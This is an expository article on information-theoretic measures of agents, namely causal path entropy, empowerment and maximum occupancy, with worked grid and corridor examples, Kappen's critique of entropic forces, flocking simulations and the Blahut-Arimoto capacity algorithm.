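# Measuring Artificial Agents by the Futures They Can Reach: Path Entropy, Empowerment and Occupancy as Measures of Intelligence

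## What it means to measure an agent by its open futures

An artificial agent is a program or machine that acts on its surroundings, registers what has changed, and acts again. Evaluators usually judge such agents by setting them tasks and counting successes. Researchers in artificial life, physics and neuroscience have suggested instead measuring how many distinct futures an agent can still reach from its current state. A person with savings, for example, can reach more futures than someone who is bankrupt. On this view, intelligent behaviour consists at least partly in keeping such options open, and each version of the idea has a formula for measuring how open they are. The formulas alone do not show whether these measurements can also be used to compare and evaluate artificial agents.

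### States, actions and paths

The usual model runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a full description of its situation at the level of detail the evaluator has chosen. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to the next state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

Take a room of nine cells, three by three. The agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. Its state is the cell it occupies. The south-east corner is a pit. Here is the room, with each cell showing how many different cells the agent could occupy one step later:

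```
3  4  3
4  5  4
3  4  1
```

The pit is an *absorbing state*, one that the agent cannot leave, so its count is 1. Death and an empty energy store are the usual examples of absorbing states. On a dry floor, every transition probability is 0 or 1. On a wet floor, a step north from the centre might succeed with probability 0.9 and leave the agent in place with probability 0.1.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that picks at random among its five actions gives each a probability of 0.2 everywhere outside the pit. A *path* is a sequence of states, or of actions and states, so "centre, east cell, north-east corner" is a path of two steps. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead to count. From the north-west corner, the agent can reach 3 cells within one step, 6 within two and all 9 within four. Instead of a sharp cut-off, some authors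 use a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply whatever happens k steps ahead by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, something ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same thing now.

### Counting in bits

Counting cells works when outcomes are certain. To handle chance, the theories rely almost entirely on three quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution:

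$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and N equally likely outcomes have log2 N bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one variable gives about another. For an action A and a next state S′ it is

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A),$$

the uncertainty about the next state minus what remains of it once the action is known. If four buttons each light their own lamp, and the agent presses them equally often, the presses carry 2 bits about the lamps. If the lamps light at random, the presses carry 0 bits, although the entropy of the lamps is still 2.

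*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce. An agent at the middle of the west wall has five actions but only four possible outcomes, because stepping west and staying put both leave it where it is. If it chooses its actions uniformly at random, the outcomes have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and its action carries 1.92 bits of information about the next cell. The capacity is 2 bits, which the agent reaches by making the four outcomes equally likely.

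### One idea, three proposals

The idea is older than the formulas. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) traces it to the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's maxim, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Players of the board game Othello call it mobility, the number of moves open to a player, which is a good rough guide to who is winning.

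In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single utility function, a score for ranking situations, that would work for any creature without redesign. Their other paper of that year, *Empowerment*, motivates the idea with sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee and a bank balance. These seemingly separate goods all give their owner more options, and the researchers summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. They did not use the number of available actions because many actions may have the same result, and an agent with a hundred actions but only one perceptible outcome has no control.

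*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, April 2013) counts whole paths and simulates systems that are pushed toward states with a greater diversity of paths ahead of them. The push comes from *causal path entropy*, the entropy of all paths from the present state to the horizon. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross calls the idea a "grand unified theory of intelligence", while an outside researcher, Simon DeDeo, calls the paper provocative and "not science as usual".

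The *maximum occupancy principle* is the most recent of the three. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, a Barcelona group that includes Rubén Moreno-Bote, proposed in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022) that agents maximise the discounted entropy of their future actions and state transitions. On this account, food and other rewards matter only because they let the agent keep moving. The journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024).

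These three quantities have different values even in the nine-cell room. An agent that starts at the centre of the dry floor and takes two steps can end in any of 9 cells, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits. It can reach those cells by 21 distinct sequences of cells, and if it acts at random, its path entropy is 4.32 bits. There are 25 possible sequences of actions, including those that bump into walls, so the action entropy that the occupancy principle rewards is 4.64 bits, ignoring discounting. An evaluator who asks for "the number of open futures" therefore has to specify which quantity they mean.

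### An objective for the agent, or a yardstick for the evaluator

All three groups proposed an *objective*, something for an agent to pursue. Klyubin and his co-authors proposed a utility function, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a force, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that the goal of behaviour is to occupy path space. Most of the literature still proposes objectives. For example, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) presents path entropy as what agents should maximise. A *yardstick*, by contrast, is a number that an evaluator computes from outside, for an agent that may be pursuing a high score, a customer's refund, or no particular goal.

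The case for open futures as an agent's objective does not carry over to their use as a measure of intelligence. A simulation in which an option-seeking agent ends up balancing a pole shows that seeking options can produce clever-looking behaviour. An evaluator needs roughly the converse: agents that are clever on other grounds should score high, and inept ones low. Suppose the agent in the room is asked to carry a parcel to the north-west corner and wait there. A competent agent ends up in a cell with 3 next cells, while an incompetent one that stays in the centre has 5. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note the same problem for the objective: an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a goal state that has low empowerment. A designer can work around this by giving the agent another drive as well, but an evaluator using the measure would rank the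 incompetent agent above the competent one.

The natural reply is to average over many goals. An agent that can steer to many places should do well on most goals scattered across an environment, even if it scores badly on the parcel. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) bases its proposal on the hypothesis that empowerment tracks mean reward across diverse goals. This is an empirical claim, and it could fail where the goals people care about cluster in places with few exits.

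The researchers who introduced these measures did allow for outside observers to use them. The 2005 work notes that an experimenter can compute an agent's empowerment externally, without the agent's knowledge. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest in passing that their result might yield physical measures of how adaptive and sophisticated a system is. Salge and colleagues describe a test in which experimenters evolve agents toward some other objective, then check whether the agents' empowerment has risen.

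Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) did something close to this in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded seven kinds of agent playing three Atari games and (for five of the seven) Minecraft, over 2 billion time steps, and computed the scores afterwards from the recordings. Across the 26 pairings of agent and game, empowerment correlated 0.41 with task reward and 0.66 with similarity to human play. This is only modest support for using empowerment to evaluate agents, because there were just 26 data points and the estimator covered a single step ahead, using screens shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. A simpler statistic, the entropy of the images the agent saw, correlated more strongly with both task reward (0.54) and similarity to human play (0.89).

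### Why evaluators want a measure without a task list

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence comes from *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their full measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that nobody can apply this measure directly to a real agent. In practice, evaluators use benchmarks, which are finite lists of tasks with a check for success on each.

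Song and colleagues object that such lists take a lot of human labour to write, and that a benchmark measures success only at the goals its designers thought to include. If an agent is getting better at something else, or quietly pursuing something else, its score may not change. The second objection seems more serious, at least for anyone worried about safety, because spending more money on the same kind of task would not solve the problem.

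Benchmarks are also expensive to run, but that is a poor reason to count open futures instead. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of taking one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports skipping one pairing of model and benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000. Counting open futures saves the work of writing and grading tasks, but an evaluator still has to run the agent many times to learn what its actions bring about. Song and colleagues generated 800 runs for their toy games alone.

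Hiding the goal is a different remedy from removing it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) places agents in interactive puzzles without telling them the objective, so they have to work out what to aim for, but the designers have still set one. Empowerment is defined without a goal, which makes it attractive to evaluators but also causes the parcel problem.

### A property of the situation, or of the agent

A grandmaster and a beginner who each play from the same chess position have the same legal moves and the same empowerment.

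Empowerment is a property of a situation, meaning the state together with the body and world that determine what actions can do. It is a channel capacity, which is the maximum mutual information over every way the sender could behave, so it depends on the channel and not on the sender's actual behaviour. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, say that the maximising policy is "a device for scoring the state", not a prediction of what anyone will do there. Causal path entropy is also a property of the present state. The occupancy principle can measure a state under a particular policy or, by taking the best value over all policies,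 the state alone.

An evaluator comparing two language models needs a measure that distinguishes the grandmaster from the beginner, so it must depend on the agent's policy. *Effective empowerment* meets this requirement because it is the mutual information between an agent's actual actions and later states, averaged over the states the agent visits. The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which contrasts it with the highest value any policy could reach and notes that it is well defined for every agent, whatever the agent maximises. Matusch and colleagues describe the same contrast as having many options versus using many options.

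Effective empowerment can be zero even where capacity is highest. Suppose an agent starts at the west wall, where the capacity is 2 bits, and pursues one-step empowerment as its objective. The centre has 5 next cells and the wall only 4, so the agent always steps east, and once in the centre it stays there. The centre has the highest empowerment in the room, at 2.32 bits, but the agent's action is certain at every step and so carries no information, which makes its effective empowerment zero. An agent that acts at random next to the wall has an effective empowerment of 1.92 bits.

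## Measuring the entropy of future paths

A stretched rubber band pulls back because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so as heat shuffles them, they tend to crumple and the band shortens. Physicists call this pull an *entropic force*. It equals the temperature multiplied by how steeply the entropy rises as the band changes length, or F = T∇S.

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this formula and put causal path entropy in place of the entropy of the band's present arrangements.

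### The definition and the force

For a present state x and a horizon τ, causal path entropy is

$$S_c(x,\tau) = -k_B\sum_{\text{paths}} \Pr(\text{path}\mid x)\,\ln \Pr(\text{path}\mid x).$$

Every path in the sum starts at x and lasts for a time τ. The original uses an integral instead of a sum because moving objects trace continuous curves. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, puts the result into the physical units of entropy. Without it, and with base-2 logarithms, the same expression gives the entropy in bits. The probability of each path averages over everything the surroundings might do while the system moves.

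To turn the entropy into a push, compare S_c at the present state with S_c at the states right next to it, and push towards wherever it rises fastest:

$$F = T_c\,\nabla S_c.$$

The force is proportional to T_c, the *causal path temperature*, which is not a physical temperature. T_c and τ are the only free parameters.

Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force vanishes. If the dynamics are the same everywhere, as in empty space without walls, moving the starting point shifts every path equally and leaves their entropy unchanged. If τ shrinks to zero, the paths have no time to diverge. If the system and its environment are both deterministic, each state has only one possible path, so the path entropy is always zero.

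That last case should worry an evaluator. In a world without chance, a state with a hundred exits and a state with one exit both have a causal path entropy of zero, unless someone supplies a random rule for choosing among the exits. (The 4.32 bits for the nine-cell room came from an agent that acts at random.)

Wissner-Gross and Freer supply the randomness with heat. In their simulations, a heat bath at temperature T_r gives the forced objects a fresh random kick at short, regular intervals. The force on an object then works out as

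$$F = \frac{2T_c}{T_r}\,\big\langle f(0)\cdot(-\ln \Pr(\text{path}))\big\rangle,$$

where f(0) is the first kick on a path and the brackets average over all paths. The recipe is to imagine many random futures, note which way the first kick went in each, and give more weight to a kick if the path it began is individually improbable, as paths are when there are many of them. The weights take in every moving part of the system, including parts that receive no push. The imagined futures have no plan in them. They show what would happen if the object drifted.

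### Four simulations

In the simplest simulation, a particle drifts in a two-dimensional box. The force acts along both axes and pushes the particle towards the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position would also move slowly towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

The next system is a pole hinged to a cart, hanging down at the start. Balancing such a pole is a standard test problem in control and a standard model of walking on two legs. The force acts only on the cart, but the cart swings the pole up and keeps it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole takes little energy to tip to any other angle, so staying upright keeps every angle within reach. A whirling pole would also pass through every angle, but it would always spin in the same direction, which limits its range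 of angular momenta.

The other two systems imitate puzzles that researchers have given to animals. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disk stands for the animal, and the force acts only on this disk. One small disk lies outside a tube and another lies inside it. The tube is too narrow for the large disk to enter. The large disk knocks the outer disk into the tube, where it hits the inner disk and frees it. The large disk can then bump the freed disk directly.

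In the cooperation puzzle, two disks sit in separate compartments, and the force on each is computed independently. A string runs between two handles, and pulling it brings a target object within reach. The disks line up their positions and push down on both handles together, which brings the target to them. Wissner-Gross and Freer made teamwork necessary by choosing the masses and drag so that a synchronised pull moves the target much more strongly than a one-sided pull, and by placing the disks asymmetrically so that they had to coordinate when to start.

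In all four systems, interesting behaviour appeared only when two conditions were both met. The characteristic energy of the forcing, k_B T_c, had to exceed the characteristic energy of the system, which for the pole is the energy needed to lift it from hanging. The horizon also had to exceed the system's natural time scale, which for the pole is the time it takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity. If either condition failed, the pole would stay hanging.

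These results are striking for a formula with two parameters. But they come from only four hand-built systems, and the explanations are openly heuristic. The Letter describes what moved where but gives no values of S_c for the states before and after. It is also unclear how much of the intelligence comes from the simulator that predicts every collision. A more basic problem is that the force may not exist.

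### Is the entropy the same everywhere?

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force in these examples should be exactly zero.

The argument concerns *Markov* processes, in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and not on how the system got there. The probability of a path is then a product of one-step probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the entropy of the path is a sum of one-step entropies, each averaged over the places where the system might be by then:

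$$S(x_0) = s(x_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{x}\Pr(x_t = x\mid x_0)\,s(x).$$

Here T is the number of steps and s(x) is the entropy of the single step out of x. (For continuous states, the inner sum becomes an integral.)

Suppose each step consists of a predictable change plus Gaussian noise. The possible next states then form a bell curve. The predictable part, which includes gravity, hinges and the weight of the pole, moves the centre of the curve but does not change its width. The entropy depends only on the width, and in one dimension it is ½ log2(2πeν) bits, where ν is the variance of the noise.

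If ν is the same in every state, then so is s. Its average is then s however the system spreads out, so the path entropy is T times s from every starting point and has no gradient to follow. Kappen adds that the noise in the four simulations is the same in every state, so the published mechanism cannot explain the published behaviour.

The formula for the heat-bath force gives the same result, at least away from walls. There, the improbability of a path depends on the squares of its kicks, so equal kicks to the left and right get the same weight and cancel.

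Kappen considers whether the trouble comes from dividing time into steps, but finds that the force is zero for any step size, however small. In continuous time, the path entropy itself stops making sense. Each halving of the step takes half a bit off every one-step entropy and doubles the number of steps, so the total goes to minus infinity.

The standard fix is to measure entropy relative to a second process with the same noise but a different predictable part. This *relative entropy* is finite and depends on the starting state. In one dimension, it equals half the expected integral of u²/ν over time, where u is the difference between the two predictable parts. Control theorists would interpret it as the control effort needed to steer one process away from the other. Kappen accepts that the slope of this relative entropy might supply the reported force. But this measure requires a second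 process, and the original proposal does not specify one.

Walls are one of two further possible solutions. If walls absorb whatever hits them, probability is lost near the edge and the entropy can depend on the starting point, but the behaviour then comes entirely from the walls. Kappen points out, however, that all four examples specify elastic collisions, and that a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that continues straight, so bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged.

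The other way to avoid this objection is to measure the entropy of only some of the system's variables and leave the rest hidden. The measured variables need not form a Markov process by themselves, in which case their path entropy is no longer the sum of one-step entropies. Kappen thinks this might account for the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not for the box or the pole, and notes that the original paper does not list partial observation as a requirement.

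Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply. The other comment from that year, Canessa (2013), *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, is about priority. It compares their main equations with similar ones from Canessa's 2004 model of particles forming an elastic body. Canessa's sums run over the states of a system and have no horizon, so they do not help settle whether the path version has a slope.

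### A corridor of five cells

A corridor five cells long is enough to work through the dispute by hand. A walker steps left or right with probability ½ each, and the horizon is two steps. The result depends on what happens at the end walls.

Suppose a walker at the wall must step inward. From cell 1, the first step is certain (0 bits) and the second is a coin flip (1 bit), for a total of 1 bit. From cell 2, the first step is a coin flip, and half the time it leads to cell 1, where the next step is certain, so the total is 1.5 bits. From cell 3, both steps are coin flips, so the total is 2 bits. The entropy rises by half a bit per cell towards the middle, and the force points that way.

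Suppose that a blocked move leaves the walker where it is. At cell 1, a coin flip decides between staying and moving, which is still 1 bit. Each step now adds 1 bit from any cell, so every cell scores 2 bits over two steps. As in Kappen's case, path entropy then doesn't favor any cell over another.

The table adds two more rules for the wall.

| What happens at the wall | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
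|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walker must step inward | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A blocked move leaves it in place | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stepping past the wall is fatal | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only paths that stay inside count, all equally likely | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.58 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the walker flips the same coin, and two flips always have 2 bits of entropy. A cell scores less than 2 bits only if different sequences of flips lead to the same path. This happens at a wall that forces the walker inward, because heads and tails both move it to cell 2. It also happens after a fatal step, because the remaining flip no longer affects the path. Where a blocked move leaves the walker in place, every sequence of flips produces a different path, so every cell scores 2 bits.

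This also shows that the mirror-image argument about elastic walls works when paths include both position and momentum, as Wissner-Gross and Freer define them. A particle that bounces off a wall arrives with a different momentum from one that flew straight to the same spot, so the two paths stay distinct and the bounce does not reduce the entropy. Recording only positions would merge the two paths and give a lower entropy near the walls.

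Wissner-Gross and Freer state that "paths that run outside the allowed phase space region have probability zero". If the walls are elastic, this is true but has no effect, since no path ever runs outside. If it means that the wall removes the paths that would cross it and leaves the rest, then the bottom row of the table applies and the centre has the highest path entropy. The derivation, however, goes on to treat the first step as a full bell curve, which cannot be exactly right beside a wall that no path may cross. The text supports either reading, but the elastic one fits the stated collisions, and on that reading Kappen is right about the box.

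Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, adopted the reading in the bottom row. They take the principle to mean that all available future paths are equally probable, so the chance of entering a state is proportional to the number of paths beyond it. In their toy example, one door has four further options behind it and another has one, but nobody knows which door is which. Suppose each of eight agents is equally likely to end at any of the five final options. Averaged over the two possible layouts, the chance that all eight pick the same door is about 17%, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin.

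Kappen's zero does not apply to this version, because the probability of each step now depends on what can follow it. But the equal probabilities reflect the observer's ignorance of the agents' long-term choices rather than how anything actually moves. An evaluator who used them would be measuring the shape of the tree of options, regardless of how likely an agent is to take each branch.

A simulation can also show a force where the exact entropy has no slope, because it estimates the entropy. In *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) have each agent generate random hypothetical trajectories. They measure how widely the positions in each trajectory scatter around their average, and use that area as a stand-in for the inverse of the path's probability. An obstacle on the left cuts short the trajectories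 that set off to the left, so these cover less area and get less weight, and the force points right.

That rule works well for avoiding obstacles. As the trajectories lengthened, 800 such agents in a square 80 agent-widths across formed short chains, then a labyrinth, then a pattern of cells. But scatter is not the same as entropy, which is constant across starting states under Kappen's conditions while scatter still varies. Hornischer and colleagues also equate an agent's "cognitive competence" with its ability to maximise its hypothetical moves, and measure that competence by how strongly the agent responds to the entropy. This makes the link between open futures and competence true by definition, so their simulation cannot test it.

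### Flocks that maximise what they might see

A more recent model avoids most of these difficulties by changing where the variety comes from. *Environmental Path-Entropy and Collective Motion* (Devereux and Turner, *Physical Review Letters*, 2023) simulates disks moving on an unbounded plane. At each step a disk has five possible moves: keep going at normal speed, speed up, slow down, turn 15 degrees left, or turn 15 degrees right. It looks six steps ahead through every sequence of these moves, assuming that the other disks will continue in straight lines.

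Its state is what it would see. A ring of sensors around the disk registers black where another disk blocks the view and white elsewhere. For each of the five moves, the disk collects all the views that could follow, about 3,900 of them, and computes the entropy of that collection. Then it makes the move with the highest entropy. (Strictly, this is the entropy of the views pooled over all the paths, and the order in which they occur drops out.)

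The disks have no rule for staying together or facing the same way, but with fast movement and moderate turning they form tight, aligned flocks. Other settings give rotating clusters or disordered swarms. The flocks let through about half the light, roughly as some real bird flocks do, which gives a little outside support. Cohesion needed a horizon of about three steps or more, and somewhere between 10 and 100 sensors.

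Kappen's argument barely applies here, because the variety comes from moves the disk could make but hasn't, not from a heat bath. Many positions also give the same view, so some moves lead to much more varied views than others.

Devereux and Turner then added noise in two places, using groups of 250 disks. *Cognitive noise* affects only a disk's predictions, in which the other disks turn at random as they move. *Post-decision noise* affects the disk's own heading after it has chosen. They measured order as the length of the average heading, which is 1 when all the disks face the same way and near 0 when they face in random directions.

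A little cognitive noise made the flock more orderly. Order peaked when the imagined turns had a typical size of 5 to 7 degrees, and in the largest cluster it rose by about 1%, which halved the remaining disorder. The flock lost its alignment only at around 45 degrees of cognitive noise, compared with around 12 degrees of post-decision noise. Very low post-decision noise also increased order slightly, but this effect was nearly ten times weaker and significant only within the largest cluster.

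Devereux and Turner attribute the peak to the fact that real neighbours wobble. By several estimates, the wobble in a nearly noise-free flock is about 5 to 11 degrees, so a disk whose model includes a similar amount predicts its neighbours better than one whose model has them moving in straight lines. The score a disk assigns to a move therefore depends on its model of the world as well as on the world itself.

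They do not explain the eventual collapse in the same way, but a likely cause is that when its neighbours turn wildly, a disk's future views are varied whichever move it makes, so all five moves score about the same entropy.

### Reading the number from outside

All these models use path entropy as an objective. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) is a rare example of its use as a measure. It explicitly drops the claim that intelligent systems maximise causal path entropy, and uses the formula only to describe how varied the futures from each starting state are in a toy model of a poverty trap. The model must specify the actions open to the people in it, such as steering away from the threshold of the trap, because otherwise the entropy describes only what happens to them.

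Evaluators of artificial agents could similarly use a model of the environment, a horizon and a random rule for moving to compute the path entropy of an agent's starting and final states. Path entropy would fall for a robot that had locked itself in a cupboard and rise for one that had found the key to the next room, but the change would describe each robot's situation rather than its skill.

The difficulty is that the entropy rises with any kind of variety, whoever causes it. For an agent with a stated policy, it splits into two parts:

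$$H(\text{path}) = I(\text{actions};\text{path}) + H(\text{path}\mid\text{actions}).$$

The mutual information is the part of the variety that the agent's actions account for. The other term is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, which is due to noise in the world.

An agent stands in the middle of the corridor and takes one step, choosing left or right by a fair coin. On a dry floor, its path entropy is 1 bit, all of it from the action. On a slippery floor, where one step in ten goes the wrong way, the path entropy is still 1 bit, but only 0.53 bits come from the action and 0.47 come from the floor. If half the steps go the wrong way, the path entropy remains 1 bit even though the agent has no control over where it goes.

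The problem is worse for an agent with a goal. Suppose it always tries to step right, because its goal is there. Its path entropy is 0 on the dry floor and 0.47 bits on the slippery floor. An evaluator who ranked robots by path entropy would give a robot a lower score after its faulty motor was repaired, because its movements would become more predictable.

Comparisons between environments have the same problem. A television showing static adds path entropy to every state of the room it is in, even if the agent cannot reach the switch. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) describes a "kicked" variant of causal entropic forcing that excludes this uncontrolled variation by counting only what the agent's first action causes.

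## Measuring control with empowerment

Static on a television that the agent cannot switch off adds nothing to its empowerment, because empowerment counts only the part of the future that depends on the agent's actions. For an agent in state s with a horizon of n steps, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s).$$

The agent commits to a sequence of n actions in advance. This sequence is like a message sent through a channel, with the final state S_n as the output. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the sequences. Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's sensor reading instead of the final state, which makes no difference if the sensor registers the full state.

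The mutual information is again the uncertainty about the outcome minus what remains for someone who knows the actions:

$$I = H(S_n\mid s) - H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n,\,s).$$

The static adds the same number of bits to both entropies, so it cancels. One-step empowerment in the middle of the slippery corridor is therefore 0.53 bits, the part of the path entropy that comes from the agent's action.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can have high empowerment while staying in a small area, as long as it can switch between many states there.

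In a world without chance, the sequence of actions fixes the final state, so the entropy of the final state given the actions is zero. Empowerment is then the largest possible entropy of the final state, which is log2 N when the agent can reach N states. The agent achieves this by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Causal path entropy is zero in such a world unless someone supplies a random rule for acting. Empowerment doesn't need one to be supplied, because it is defined as a maximum over such rules.

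### Counting cells

Klyubin and colleagues began with an endless grid, on which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps, it can be in any cell up to n moves away. There are 4 cells exactly one move away, 8 cells exactly two moves away and 4k cells exactly k moves away, so

$$N = 1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1.$$

In the corner of a large room, walls block two of the four moves, so the agent can reach only (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cells in n steps.

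| Horizon | Action sequences | Cells reachable in the open | Empowerment (bits) | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 | 21 | 4.39 |

Over five steps, the agent has 3,125 sequences but only 61 places to end up, because many sequences lead to the same cell.

Next, the researchers put a box on the grid and recomputed the five-step values with the same formula. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, so an agent beside it can reach only 58 cells (5.86 bits). If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, its empowerment is higher near the box, reaching 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, every cell has the same 5.93 bits as on the empty grid.

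*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves the general version of the last result. An agent's empowerment over what it observes can't exceed its empowerment over the states themselves. The two are equal only if the agent's sensors can distinguish all the final states that the best choice of actions would reach.

In a 10-by-10 maze, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This is useful because an agent can work out its empowerment from its immediate surroundings, whereas the average distance requires a map of the whole maze. But Salge and colleagues note that the relationship can't hold everywhere, since the world may be completely different just beyond the agent's horizon.

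The other founding paper, by the same three researchers, varied the agent's body. A source at the centre of a grid emits a signal that weakens with distance. The agent's sensor has up to 20 sampling points and reports only which one receives the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm selected sensors for high four-step empowerment, with a tiny penalty for each sampling point.

The best sensor for an agent ten cells from the source gave it 4.32 bits of empowerment, which is log2 20, so it could bring about any of the 20 readings. For an agent 20 cells away along both axes, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits, which corresponds to seven readings. The sensors evolved near the source registered roughly where the agent was relative to it, while those evolved far away registered only the source's direction. An evaluator could therefore raise a robot's empowerment by giving it a better camera, without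 changing anything it can do to the room.

### When actions are unreliable

If the same action can lead to several states, counting is no longer enough, because the outcomes of different actions overlap. The standard method for finding the capacity is the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
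2. For each sequence a, compute how distinctive its outcomes are:

$$d_a = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s'\mid b)}.$$

3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d_a, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d_a, weighted by the current probabilities, stops rising. That average is the empowerment.

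The agent at the middle of the west wall needs only one round. Its five actions start with probability 0.2 each. Stepping west and staying put both leave it where it is, so it stays there with probability 0.4. This makes d equal to log2(1/0.4) = 1.32 for those two actions and log2(1/0.2) = 2.32 for the other three. After step 3, the two redundant actions have probability 0.125 each and the others have 0.25 each. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and the value has risen from 1.92 bits to the maximum of 2 bits.

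Noise makes the calculation longer. Suppose an agent beside a ditch can wait, which always leaves it where it is, or jump, which gets it across half the time. If it chooses each action with equal probability, its choice provides 0.311 bits of information about where it ends up. One round of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm lowers the probability of jumping from 0.5 to 0.464 and raises the information to 0.317 bits. With further rounds, the probability converges to 0.4 and the information to 0.322 bits, which is the agent's empowerment.

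*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states. For the ditch, the unreliable jump raises that number from 1 to 2^0.322, or about 1.25.

They also computed three-step empowerment for a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid, where a move goes in a random direction a fifth of the time. The effective number of successor states ranged from about 5 to about 16. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it also rose within two steps of a waiting passenger, where the taxi could pick the passenger up. Once the passenger was on board, it rose near the destination, where the taxi could drop the passenger off. The taxi must visit both places to do its job, although the calculation includes no information about the job.

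### From exact values to learned estimates

With five actions, there are 9,765,625 action sequences to consider at a horizon of 10 and about 95 trillion at a horizon of 20. The calculation for one state also doesn't help with its neighbours, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* points out, so the algorithm must start again in each state.

Continuous actions can make empowerment infinite. If an agent can set a dial to any real number and a noiseless sensor reads it exactly, the agent can encode an unlimited message in the decimal places. Jung and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise and estimate the sums from random samples. Their method worked on standard control problems but was too slow to run while the agent was acting.

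*C-STEP* (2026) shows that for a deterministic agent with a small amount of added noise, the noise contributes the same constant to empowerment in every state. The amount of noise therefore does not affect the ranking of states, but empowerment in bits grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

Researchers turned to neural networks for larger problems. In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced a *variational* estimator, in which a network q sees the starting and final states and guesses which actions came between. The better it guesses, the more the actions must have mattered:

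$$I \;\geq\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S_n)\big].$$

The right-hand side is only a lower bound, so a weak network underestimates the agent's empowerment. Finding the capacity also requires searching over ways of acting. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) reports that Skillset Empowerment, a leading method of this kind, may have to compute the bound for thousands of slightly different policies.

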